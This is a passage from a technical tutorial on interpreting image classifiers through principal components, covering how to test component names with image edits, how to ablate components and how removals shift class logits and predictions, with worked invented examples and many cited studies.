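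| Edit | If the component carries stripes | If it carries grass | If it carries both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a zebra plain brown, keep the grass | score falls | no change | score falls |
| Replace the grass with sand, keep the stripes | no change | score falls | score falls |
| Paint stripes on a horse | score rises | no change | score rises |

The second row is easy to leave out, but editing only the stripes would give the same result for a pure stripe component and a mixed one.

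Mahner and colleagues made edits of this kind, such as turning a white toilet black, making bottles more curved and changing the background behind a manhole cover. The dimensions mostly changed as expected from their labels. These were a few examples rather than a systematic test, and the "animal" dimension shows that some names can be misleading even when a set of dimensions generally passes such checks.

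A language model can automate the cycle of guessing and testing. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built an agent that proposes a feature, edits or generates images to test it, and then predicts which new images will get high and low scores. When the predictions fail, it revises its description of the feature. In one case it first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their "educational settings". The highest scores went to images of children interacting with the bear, so the agent narrowed the description to "child interaction". The researchers tested the agent on 130 models with deliberately built-in dependencies, and its answers improved with each round. The agent tests a model's output, but it needs only a score for each image, so it should also work with a component score.

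Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, consider this kind of testing impractical for thousands of features but feasible for a few dozen, and they still want a person to check the names. For principal components, it would make sense to run the ablations first and then focus this work on the components whose ablation changes a prediction.

Image editors often change more than the requested feature. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a check that aligns the original and edited images, marks the target region, and requires enough change inside it and very little outside. If the edit is meant to remove a zebra's stripes, this check would catch changes to the grass but not the removal of the mane, since the mane and stripes are both on the animal.

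Second, a network may respond differently to an image just because a computer generated it. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) paired real photographs with generated versions that kept the same structure, and the relevant neurons activated more strongly for the real image in 68.1% of pairs. So if the score falls when an editor removes a zebra's stripes, part of the fall might come from the editing. One control is to have the same editor redraw the zebra with its stripes and compare the two edited versions. Pairs of real photographs avoid the problem, but two that differ in only one feature are hard to find.

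### Blurring parts of aircraft

Blurring a region is a cruder edit that needs no image generator. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried it on a classifier that sorts photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma took the features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few features in a large learned dictionary. The dictionary had 8,192 features for vectors of 768 numbers, so unlike principal components, the features can't all be at right angles to each other.

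Sharma chose eight features that seemed to represent parts such as landing gear, cockpits and cabin windows. For each feature, he took the 50 image patches that activated it most and blurred either each patch or a random one in the same image. He then repeated the test with larger regions, covering up to 3 × 3 positions of the 7 × 7 grid.

| Blurred region | Fall in the feature's activation | Fall in the correct class's logit | Predictions changed |
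|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the feature responds to | 0.31 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Random patch | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.5% |
| Expanded region around that patch | 1.58 | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Expanded random region | 0.29 | 1.07 | 4.5% |

The features responded to these regions, and the classifier used something in them, but this is weak evidence that the features are named correctly. An expanded region covers up to 18% of the image, so blurring the landing gear also blurs part of the engine and fuselage. The random region used for comparison may fall on empty sky, where blurring would probably have little effect. All 50 top patches for the "rear landing gear" feature also came from Boeing 737s, so the blurring test can't establish whether the feature represents landing gear in general or something specific to that aircraft.

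Sharma also set each feature to zero inside the network. Even when he did this at every position, the correct class's logit fell by only 0.098 on average, and no predictions changed. So the eight named features alone can't account for the 22%. Sharma's explanation is that the evidence for an aircraft family is spread over many features and positions, and he treats the feature names as approximate.

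### Channels that concentrate on a cat's tail

Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, went from a region of an image to the parts of the network that represent it. He marked the tail by hand in one photograph of a Birman, a breed of cat. He then traced each channel of the last layer back to the pixels to produce a picture of what it responded to, and calculated how much of the picture's energy fell on the tail. (A channel is one of the c numbers at each position, so these were individual neurons' outputs rather than principal components.)

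This gave a ranking of all the channels. Shu used the ranking to remove the channels from the network for every Birman in the test set. The table shows the average probability the classifier gave to "Birman".

| Channels removed | Tail channels first | Random order | Tail channels last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The random figures are averages over 50 orders. The ranking from a single photograph carried over to the rest of the breed, which shows that it picks out channels that matter for the prediction, but not that those channels represent tails. Birmans have dark fur on the face, ears and legs as well as the tail, so the same channels might respond to dark fur anywhere. Rankings based on another part of the cat or on the background would help settle this, but Shu didn't report any. Recolouring the tail, and separately the ears, would be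 a more direct test.

### When one component carries two features

Sometimes no single name passes the tests because the component mixes features. PCA forces its components to be at right angles to each other, but a network's features need not be. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes the hypothesis that networks have several interpretable directions that are not at right angles.

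Suppose a network represents stripes along (1, 0) and grass along (0.6, 0.8), about 53 degrees apart. Suppose also that the two features vary independently, each with variance 1. The covariance matrix is then

C = [1.36  0.48; 0.48  0.64]

Its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4. The first component points halfway between stripes and grass, and the second is at right angles to it. One unit of either feature raises the first score by 0.89. One unit of stripes raises the second score by 0.45, while one unit of grass lowers it by the same amount. So the first component represents "stripes and grass", the second represents "stripes rather than grass", and neither feature has a component of its own. Ablating the first component would remove most of both features.

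A component can mix features even when they are at right angles to each other. If stripes and grass have equal variance and tend to occur together, the first component again lies halfway between them, because the photographs vary most in that direction. A more balanced set of images, with zebras on sand and horses on dry grass, would help with mixing caused by features occurring together, but not with mixing caused by features that aren't at right angles.

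Dey and colleagues tested whether PCA can recover known features. They built a bank of 28 artificial edge filters, similar to those in the first layer of InceptionV1. The filters differed in frequency (how closely spaced the edges are), angle, and phase (which side of an edge is dark). They collected the filters' responses to photographs, decomposed these responses with four methods, and looked at synthesised images for each component.

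PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle, whether Dey and colleagues kept three components or six. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions and doesn't require them to be perpendicular, recovered all three features. The other two methods recovered none. Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA may have missed angle because it requires perpendicular directions.

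This is plausible, but they didn't test the constraint separately from the other differences between the methods. On the actual first layer of InceptionV1, PCA with 16 components found angle but missed frequency and one of four colour contrasts. In the second layer it missed only that colour contrast. Independent component analysis found every expected feature in both layers. The researchers judged the images themselves and knew which features they were looking for, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain. At the least, the absence of an "angle" component doesn't mean that the network fails to represent angle.

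If edits show that two features change the same component, the component should get a compound name, such as "stripes and grass". The experimenter can also check whether a pair of components together captures both features and, if so, ablate the pair, as with components of similar variance.

### Starting from names instead

Concept auditing works in the other direction. The experimenter lists features in advance, annotates which images have them, and then measures how much of a layer's variance each one explains. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, do this with a relative of PCA called partial least squares. Instead of the direction with the most variance, it looks for a combination of neurons and a combination of annotated features that vary together as much as possible:

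maximise Cov(Hu, Cv), with u and v of length one

Each row of H holds one image's activations, and each row of C holds that image's annotations, including the outcome the network is trained to predict. The method finds one pair of combinations, subtracts it, and then searches for the next. It then divides the explained variance among the features, with these shares and the unexplained share adding up to one. When two features overlap, the variance they share goes to the one with the larger weight.

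This rule is meant to avoid assigning importance to features that merely occur alongside an important one. Rane and colleagues tested it on a skin-cancer classifier that had never seen a certain microscope artefact in training. They added the artefact to the audit images, with a correlation with melanoma of up to 0.94. Their method gave it less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while a linear probe gave it up to 12%. In classifiers trained on images with the artefact, its share of the importance at the logits rose to 43% as it became more common among melanomas. However, if a network uses both stripes and grass, and the two usually occur together, the rule could understate the importance of grass.

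The unexplained share is a sign that the list of features may be incomplete. In a network that predicts age from brain scans, about 22% of the variance in the prediction remained after accounting for age and 30 other variables. This could come from features missing from the list or from known features that the network represents non-linearly, and the method can't distinguish between the two. Rane and colleagues recommend follow-up tests for any feature the method flags.

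An audit can only find features that someone thought to annotate. A list for hummingbirds might include beak length, throat colour and wing position but leave out the feeder. Someone viewing the photographs at one end of a component could still notice the feeder.

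## Removing a component and calculating the effect on class scores

Once the stripe component has passed its naming tests, the experimenter can remove it and see what the classifier predicts without it. Removal changes only the image's score on that component, and the experimenter must choose the new score. At the penultimate layer, the experimenter can then calculate the effect on every class score with simple arithmetic.

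### Choosing the new score

As before, let a be the activation vector, μ the mean, v a principal component of length one, and s = v · (a − μ) the image's score. Every removal method replaces s with a new score t:

a′ = a + (t − s)v

The methods differ only in t.

| Method | New activation vector | New score t | What remains along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | a − (v · (a − μ))v | 0 | The average value, the same for every image |
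| Full projection | a − (v · a)v | −v · μ | Nothing, not even the average |
| One-sided removal | a − max(s, 0)v | min(s, 0) | All the negative scores |
| Replacement | a + (s_other − s)v | s_other | Another image's score |

For mean ablation, the mean should come from a set that includes plain animals, since the average of zebras alone still has stripes.

Full projection measures from the origin instead of the mean. Since v · a = v · μ + s, it subtracts both the score s and the constant v · μ, which moves the average activation vector from μ to μ − (v · μ)v. The constant is the same for every image, so it carries no information about any particular one, but the later layers may still depend on it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), a study of language models, describes a direction whose value is always large and hardly varies, so it acts like a fixed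 offset. Deleting this direction would do a lot of damage and make it look informative, but replacing its value with the average would do almost no damage.

Full projection can also remove too little. If v · μ is −1 and a zebra has a stripe score of 1, then v · a is zero, and full projection leaves that zebra's representation unchanged.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for most parts of a network, but replacing activations with their mean can do more damage than replacing them with zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found this for individual neurons and channels in image classifiers, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. This is possibly because these networks turn negative activations into zeros, so a neuron's activation may often be zero but is rarely exactly its mean. A principal component usually combines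 many neurons, so zero isn't an especially common value along it.

One-sided removal is useful when the two ends of a component carry different features. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, use a version of it for spurious features such as bird feeders. They split a class's logit into one contribution per component plus a constant, then cap each spurious component's contribution at zero. They keep negative contributions because these have a different meaning. Their method changes only that class's logit, whereas the formula in the table changes the activation vector and so can affect every class.

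Because the sign of a component is arbitrary, the experimenter has to point v towards the unwanted feature before applying the formula. One-sided removal also lowers the average score, by about 0.4√λ if the scores are normally distributed with variance λ. In that case, about a third of the variance remains.

Replacing an image's score with one from another image tests a more specific change, such as what the network would predict if this zebra had that horse's stripe score. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the formula for language models. If the other image is chosen at random, the scores keep their usual average and spread but no longer match the images they are assigned to. The difference between two independent scores has variance 2λ, so random replacement changes the activations more than mean ablation does, and a stable average requires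 many draws.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish between a new value lowering performance by deleting information about the input and by inserting misleading information. To reduce the second effect, they choose the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the original model's on average. For a principal component, this means searching for a single number t.

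"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" tests a method that replaces part of a network with the constant that minimizes the model's loss. The paper compares this method with others on GPT-2-small, a language model, using sentences that the model should complete with the right person's name. For the median part of the network, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as random replacement and 11% as much as zeroing. So most of the damage from mean ablation didn't come from lost information. The parts removed were large building blocks of the network, and the gap could be smaller for a single direction. Mean ablation is still a reasonable default for principal components because it preserves the average and needs no tuning.

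### The change in a logit

At the penultimate layer, the logit of class c is z_c = w_c · a + b_c. Substituting the mean-ablated vector a − sv gives

z_c′ = w_c · (a − sv) + b_c = z_c − s(w_c · v)

The logit therefore changes by −s(w_c · v), where w_c · v is the class's logit weight along the component, or how much the logit rises when the score rises by one. This formula is exact for a score of any size. For the other methods, the change is (t − s)(w_c · v).

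Over the images used for the decomposition, the score has mean zero and variance λ. The change in the logit therefore also has mean zero, and its variance is

Var(change in z_c) = λ(w_c · v)²

Averaging the signed changes over all these images would always give zero, however much the component matters, so it's better to report the typical size of the change or to average within one class.

The formula also shows that variance alone doesn't predict the effect of a removal. Suppose the first component has variance 100 and a logit weight of 0.1 for zebra, while the tenth has variance 4 and a weight of 2. In a typical image, one standard deviation from the mean along each component, removing the first changes the zebra logit by about 1, and removing the tenth changes it by about 4.

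Scores on different principal components are uncorrelated, so these variances add up to the total variance of the logit:

Var(z_c) = Σ_k λ_k(w_c · v_k)²

Each component therefore accounts for a definite share of the variance in a class's logit. If the two components above were the only ones, the tenth component would account for 16/17 of it, or 94%. The shares are less clearly defined for directions whose scores are correlated.

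Removing a component changes the gap between the logits of classes c and d by −s((w_c − w_d) · v), so removing one that affects both logits equally can't change which of the two classes scores higher.

### A zebra with its stripes removed

In this invented example with three classes and three components, the classes have equal logits at the mean activation vector, and no other component affects the logits.

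| Component | Score of one zebra image | Zebra weight | Horse weight | Tiger weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body shape | 1.5 | 2 | 2.2 | −1 |
| Stripes | 1.0 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Grass | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Multiplying each score by the class's weight and adding up gives the logits:

zebra: 1.5 × 2 + 1.0 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 6.2

horse: 1.5 × 2.2 + 1.0 × (−2) + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.5

tiger: 1.5 × (−1) + 1.0 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.5

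Softmax turns these into a 99% probability for zebra. To mean-ablate a component, delete its term from all three sums and apply softmax again.

| Removed | Zebra logit | Horse logit | Tiger logit | Zebra | Horse | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 99% | 1% | <1% |
| Stripes | 3.2 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 42% | 57% | <1% |
| Body shape | 3.2 | −1.8 | 2.0 | 76% | 1% | 23% |
| Grass | 6.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 99% | 1% | <1% |
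| Stripes and body shape | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 35% | 35% | 29% |

Removing either the stripe component or the body-shape component lowers the zebra logit by 3, but only removing the stripes changes the label. The stripes were also evidence against "horse", so without them the horse logit rises by 2. The body shape was evidence for "horse", so without it the horse logit falls by 3.3 and tiger becomes the runner-up. An experimenter who recorded only the zebra logit would conclude that the two components matter equally.

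Without the stripe component, horse leads zebra by 0.3, entirely because of body shape. The lead would be the same for a faintly striped zebra with the same body shape score. Horse is the likely replacement because it shares many features with zebra, as is common among related classes.

Removing the grass component lowers the zebra and horse logits by 0.2 each, so the gap between them stays at 4.7. A photograph with a much larger grass score would give the same gap, although removing the component would lower its zebra logit much more.

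The removal method also affects the class scores. Suppose the mean has a coordinate of 0.5 along the stripe component. Full projection then takes another 1.5 off the zebra logit and adds 1 to the horse logit, which raises the probability of "horse" from 57% to 94%. Replacing the zebra's stripe score with −1, taken from a plain horse, raises it to 99%. Results from different experiments are therefore hard to compare unless the removal method is reported.

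Removing two components together changes each logit by exactly the sum of their separate effects. For example, removing both stripes and body shape lowers the zebra logit by 3 + 3 = 6. Changes in probability don't add this way. The separate removals reduce the zebra probability by 56 and 22 percentage points, but the joint removal reduces it by only 63, so it makes sense to compare removals by their effect on the logits.

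### Directions with no effect on the logits

If w_c · v is zero for every class, removing the component doesn't change any class score. Such directions form the null space of the final layer. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth note in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet maps 2,048 activations to 1,000 logits, so its null space has at least 1,048 dimensions.

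The direction that raises all 1,000 logits by the same amount also can't affect the prediction. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth found that this direction aligned most strongly with the first principal component of the ResNet-50's activations. Much of the variation along the highest-variance component therefore doesn't affect the prediction.

Directions that do not affect the logits can still carry recognisable content. In *Make it SING*, Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026) split each penultimate activation vector into a part that affects the logits and a part in the null space, then deleted the null-space part. They translated the vectors from before and after the deletion into CLIP's representation, where they could measure the angle between an image and a phrase such as "an image of a porcupine". A change in this angle means the deleted part contained information related to the class, even though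 the logits stayed the same.

The angle changed noticeably for some classes in a ResNet50, especially porcupines and sports cars, but typically by less than one degree in DinoViT, a vision transformer. Yadid and colleagues also moved the activations of sports cars towards "jellyfish" while staying inside the null space. For the same overall change in the CLIP representation, the angle to the jellyfish phrase changed by about 12 degrees in the ResNet50 and 5 degrees in DinoViT. The supplement to *Make it SING* treats changes of up to about 3 degrees as barely perceptible.

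The supplement also compares activation changes of equal size in different directions. Null-space changes left the logits almost the same, while random changes and changes along sensitive directions clearly shifted them. The size of an activation change therefore poorly predicts its effect on the logits.

Yadid and colleagues suggest that the ResNet50 may be relying on spurious cues and leaving some class-relevant information unused. The experiment doesn't establish this, because earlier layers may already have used the information that the final layer discards.

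Most directions lie partly inside the null space and partly outside it, and Makelov and colleagues show how such a direction can mislead. Activations may vary between inputs along a null direction but stay constant along a second direction that could affect the output. Changing the score along a combination of the two also moves the activations along the second direction, so the output changes even though neither direction influenced the ordinary predictions.

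Principal components avoid this particular problem on the images used to compute them. If the representations of those images never vary along some direction, that direction is an eigenvector of their covariance matrix with eigenvalue zero, so every component with nonzero variance is orthogonal to it.

### Variance times sensitivity

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, writes the importance of a direction as a product:

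importance = variance × sensitivity

Principal component analysis measures the variance λ along a component v, but not how sensitive the output is to that component. At a classifier's penultimate layer, λ(w_c · v)² multiplies the variance by the sensitivity, which is the squared logit weight of class c along v. Salfati's experiments were on language models. He projected GPT-2's middle-layer activations onto their highest-variance components and measured perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next word.

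| Dimensions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| all 768 | 100% | 47 |

Discarding 0.1% of the variance roughly tripled the perplexity. Salfati also reports that sensitivity was about the same in all 768 dimensions, which is hard to reconcile with this result. If sensitivity were uniform, importance would be proportional to variance, and the top eight components would hold 95% of the importance. The discrepancy may arise because he measured sensitivity by adding a little noise along one direction at a time, whereas the projection removes hundreds of directions at once and at several layers.

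Principal components seem to work better for image classifiers. *Feature Space Saturation during Training* (2020) reports that the highest-variance directions in each layer contain most of the information needed for classification, based on the networks' accuracy after projection onto those directions. Yadav's ResNet18 likewise lost almost no accuracy when it kept only the leading nine of its 512 components. But both results come from keeping a whole group of leading components, and the order within the group can still be a poor guide to which component matters most.

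To account for a class's sensitivity to each neuron, Neuhaus and colleagues multiply the neuron's activation by the class's weight for it before applying principal component analysis. A neuron with zero weight then contributes no variance. These components are specific to one class, so they're less convenient for comparing classes such as zebras and horses. A simpler option is to keep the ordinary components and rank them by λ(w_c · v)², or by λ((w_c − w_d) · v)² to compare classes c and d.

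### Removing a component from an earlier layer

At an earlier layer, the experimenter edits the activations in the same way but has to run the remaining layers to find the new logits. The change can still be written as a product:

z_c′ = z_c − s × g_c(a)

Here g_c(a) is the average slope of the logit as the score moves from zero to s. At the penultimate layer this slope is w_c · v for every image. At an earlier layer it depends on the image, because the later layers are non-linear and their response to the score depends on the other activations. The same stripe score could raise the zebra logit in an image with a horse-shaped body but leave it unchanged in an image of a deckchair. Because the slope varies, λ times a single squared weight no longer gives the variance of the change.

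In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) define a change as null relative to a set of inputs if adding it leaves the output the same for every input in the set. A direction can therefore be null for one set of photographs but affect the output for another.

Earlier layers often have a grid of positions, so a component can be removed at one position or at all of them. In the aircraft classifier that Sharma tested, suppressing a feature only at the position where it was strongest lowered the correct logit by an average of 0.007, about a fourteenth of the fall when he suppressed it everywhere. If the network next averages over 49 positions and then applies the final linear map, removing a component at one position changes the average by only 1/49 of the component's value there. A null result from a single position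 is therefore weak evidence about the component's overall effect.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) tried to include sensitivity in their analysis of these layers. They used a method based on slopes like g_c(a) to estimate how much each channel in a ResNet-50 raised or lowered the top logit for each image. They then looked for groups of channels whose contributions occurred together, and ran the same analysis on the plain activations for comparison.

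The contribution groups were more closely related to individual classes than the activation groups were, especially in the intermediate layers, and fewer channels had to be removed to eliminate a class's predictions. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on other classes. This suggests that activations alone are a weaker guide than contributions to what drives a prediction, although the groups came from a sparse autoencoder rather than principal component analysis.

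Non-linear layers also mean that the effect of removing two components together may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Suppose stripes (x) and an upright mane (y) each have a score of 1 in some image, and mean ablation sets a score to 0. The table gives the resulting evidence for "zebra" under two rules a later layer might compute.

| Removed | Both needed: max(0, x + y − 1) | Either is enough: min(1, x + y) |
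|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Stripes | 0 | 1 |
| Mane | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Under either rule, removing both features lowers the evidence by 1. Adding the effects of removing each feature separately would give a fall of 2 under "both needed" and no fall under "either is enough".

A layer that is close to linear on ordinary activations may not stay that way after an ablation, so a linear estimate based on those activations can fail after a large removal upstream. Salfati fitted a linear map to each block of Mistral 7B, a language model. The maps accounted for 17% of the variation in what the first block adds to the activations and 93% of the variation in what the last block adds. Replacing only the last block with a linear map raised perplexity by 1.71, but replacing five blocks in a row raised it by 151, partly because each replacement changed the activations that the next block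 received.

### Estimating joint removals

The most direct way to measure a joint effect is to remove several directions together. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) does this for learned concept directions in CLIP, using 100 ImageNet classes.

| Most influential concepts removed | Average fall in the logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.082 | 9.9% |
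| 5 | 0.126 | 13.2% |
| 10 | 0.226 | 16.9% |

Removing ten concepts instead of one lowered the logit about seven times as much but changed only about three times as many predictions. Presumably, the images that changed label first were near a boundary between classes, and the rest needed a larger drop in the logit.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible, since 20 components have about a million possible subsets. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, use a method called component attribution, in which a "component" is a part of the network such as a convolutional filter. They remove many random subsets and fit a linear regression to the results:

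predicted output = b + Σ θ_i over the parts that remain

Each θ_i estimates how much part i adds to the margin, averaged over cases where other parts are missing too. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class.

Their ImageNet ResNet-50 has 22,720 filters. For each image, they removed a random 5% of the filters 100,000 times, recording the margin each time, and then tested the regression on new random subsets of the same size. The predicted and actual margins had an average correlation of about 0.66. Adding up the effects of removing one filter at a time gave a correlation of only about 0.33. When they removed 10% of the filters instead, the correlations fell to 0.48 and 0.10.

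The stripes and mane example shows why the regression does better. When fitted to all four rows of the earlier table, it gives each feature a value of 0.5 under either rule, so it correctly predicts that removing both features lowers the evidence by 1. But it also predicts that removing either feature alone lowers the evidence by 0.5, which is wrong under both rules. Because the two values are the same under both rules, we can't tell from them whether the network needs both features or only one.

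The same method should work for principal components. The experimenter would mean-ablate random subsets of, say, 20 components and record a class's logit each time. A few hundred runs per image would probably be enough for so few unknowns. At the penultimate layer, the regression should return exactly s_k(w_c · v_k) for each component, so the experimenter can check the code there before using it on an earlier layer. If two components look important at the earlier layer, removing each one separately and then both together would show how they combine.

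## Following predictions as they move to related classes

When removing a feature changes the predicted label, the new label is often a similar class. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a bird classifier built on CLIP. Reducing a feature that seemed to represent blue feathers changed the prediction for a photograph of a blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder rather than principal component analysis, but it is also a direction in activation space, so the arithmetic is much the same.

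### Why one class gains more than another

Mean ablation changes the margin between classes c and d, z_c − z_d, by −s((w_c − w_d) · v). Class d overtakes c if the new margin is negative, and if several classes overtake c, the prediction moves to the one with the highest logit. Of the class weights, only those of c affect how far its logit falls, but whether d overtakes c depends on the difference between the two classes' weights along the component.

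Suppose a blue jay photograph has a score of 2 on a "blue feathers" component, with these invented weights and logits:

| Class | Weight on the component | Logit before | Logit after | Blue jay's margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | 2 | 10 | 6 | | |
| Indigo bunting | 1.8 | 7 | 3.4 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Clark's nutcracker | −1.5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | −1 |

The indigo bunting ranked second, but it is also a blue bird, so its score falls almost as much as the blue jay's. The nutcracker moves from third place to first because blue feathers were evidence against it.

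When the ablated component encodes a feature that distinguishes related classes, the prediction is likely to move to one of them. Related classes share most of their features, so the margin between them is usually small, and one or two components may account for much of it. If the component encodes a feature that the related classes share, removing it hardly changes the margins among them, and the prediction is more likely to move outside the family. For example, removing a feature common to all cats should change the prediction for a tiger image to dog or fox rather than leopard.

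At an earlier layer, the effect of a removal depends on slopes that vary from image to image instead of on the weights, so removing the same component can change the predictions for two tiger images to different classes.

### Broad distinctions in large components

The classes that differ along a given component depend on how the network organises what it learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked this out for deep linear networks, in which every layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Their network receives an item and learns to output its properties. Their smallest example has four items, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Only the animals can move, and each item also has a property of its own: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

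What the network learns depends on the matrix of correlations between items and properties. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum of patterns:

Σ_yx = s_1 p_1 q_1ᵀ + s_2 p_2 q_2ᵀ + …

Each q_k has one number per item, each p_k has one number per property, and the singular value s_k is the strength of the pattern. One pattern has positive numbers for the animals and negative ones for the plants, and it links this contrast to being able to move. Weaker patterns separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

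Saxe and colleagues also generated larger datasets by passing features down an evolutionary tree, with a small chance of mutation on each branch. Items with a more recent common ancestor therefore shared more features. The patterns followed the branches of the tree, and broader splits had larger singular values.

If training starts from small random weights, the trained hidden layer places item i at √s_k q_ik along axis k. Each q_k has length one and, in a balanced tree, averages zero unless it is the same for every item. The variance along the axis is therefore s_k divided by the number of items. So the principal components of the hidden layer are these distinctions, ranked from broad to narrow. The variance ratios are squared in the network's outputs, so a distinction with eight times the variance of another in the hidden layer has 64 times the variance in the outputs.

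The ranking has exceptions. A distinction lower in the tree can have a larger singular value than a broader one if the groups it separates are very different. Some features, such as sex, also don't follow the tree's divisions. A snowy background in photographs could be another such feature, since it appears with huskies, skiers and snowploughs.

The theory of Saxe and colleagues describes linear networks, which can't represent a rule such as "stripes count only on a horse-shaped body". It also assumes nearly uncorrelated inputs, whereas the pixels of a photograph are strongly correlated. Saxe and colleagues list "dementia in damaged networks" among the phenomena that require nonlinear processing and memory. Because ablation is deliberate damage, their theory is more useful for explaining why broad distinctions occupy large components than for predicting what a nonlinear network does after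 losing such a component.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, show one way nonlinear networks differ from linear ones. They trained networks with ReLU units, which turn negative values into zeros, to output an item's properties in three contexts. Some properties applied in every context and others in only one. The networks behaved like four linear pathways, three of which were each active in two contexts. Each of these three produced outputs for all three contexts, some of them wrong, and the other pathways learned to cancel the errors. Removing part of such a network could therefore raise the score of a class unrelated to the removed feature, because the removed part had been cancelling an error in that score.

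Real image networks show some evidence of hierarchy. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) looks for dense clusters of activation vectors and traces how they join into larger groups. Near the output, there is about one cluster per class. The animal classes split first into mammals and other animals, then into more specific types. Because the paper analyzes clusters rather than principal components, its results support the hierarchy but not the ranking by variance.

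The groups along a large component may not be clearly separated. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) split ImageNet images into four groups at the median of each of the first two principal components of a trained network. The groups overlapped in AlexNet, an older classifier trained on 1,000 classes, and separated only in a new network trained to distinguish them. Some contact between the groups is expected, because a median split halves the images even where there is no gap. But when they plotted 1,854 kinds of object on the first two components, animals, food and vehicles were also less distinct in a 1,000-class network than in one trained on eight broad classes.

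### Canary, salmon, oak and rose

Even in a perfect hierarchy, removing the largest component may do less harm than removing a small one. Suppose the mean activation vectors of the four classes are

- canary (2, 1, 0)
- salmon (2, −1, 0)
- oak (−2, 0, 1)
- rose (−2, 0, −1)

The first axis separates animals from plants, the second separates birds from fish, and the third separates trees from flowers. The average on every axis is zero, and the between-class variances are 4, 0.5 and 0.5, or 80%, 10% and 10% of the total.

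A nearest-mean classifier gives an image the label of the class whose mean is closest. A network does the same after neural collapse. The classifier is linear, with w_c = μ_c and b_c = −|μ_c|²/2, so the margin between two classes is half the difference between the image's squared distances to their means. The table shows the margins for an image at the canary mean.

| Removed | Canary over salmon | Canary over oak | Canary over rose |
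|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Animal or plant (80% of variance) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bird or fish (10%) | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Tree or flower (10%) | 2 | 9 | 9 |

Removing the first axis moves the canary to (0, 1, 0). It keeps its label because the bird-or-fish axis still separates it from every other class. The other three classes keep their labels for the same reason, on their own axes. But the runners-up change. The canary's margin over the salmon stays at 2, because both have the same weight on the first axis, while its margin over the plants falls from 9 to 1, so the plants replace the salmon as its runners-up.

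Removing the second axis moves both the canary and the salmon to (2, 0, 0), so the classifier can do no better than chance at telling them apart. The oak and the rose are unaffected.

Because the last two axes have equal variance, principal component analysis might instead return two diagonals in the same plane, each halfway between the original axes. Removing one diagonal moves the canary to (2, 0.5, −0.5), and removing the other moves it to (2, 0.5, 0.5). Both points are still closest to the canary mean. None of the four predictions changes in either case, even though the network distinguishes canary from salmon only in that plane. Removing the whole plane would make canary and salmon identical.

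### Measuring where predictions go

Real images scatter around their class means, so an ablation usually changes the predicted labels of only some images. A confusion matrix counts how many images of each true class receive each label. Subtracting the matrix before the ablation from the one after it shows which pairs of classes became harder to tell apart. Each row of the difference adds up to zero because every image still receives exactly one label.

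Suppose the images of all four classes scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The canary row then looks like this:

| Removed | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Average distance of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 2% | <1% | <1% | 1.0 |
| Animal or plant | 85% | 1% | 7% | 7% | 2.0 |
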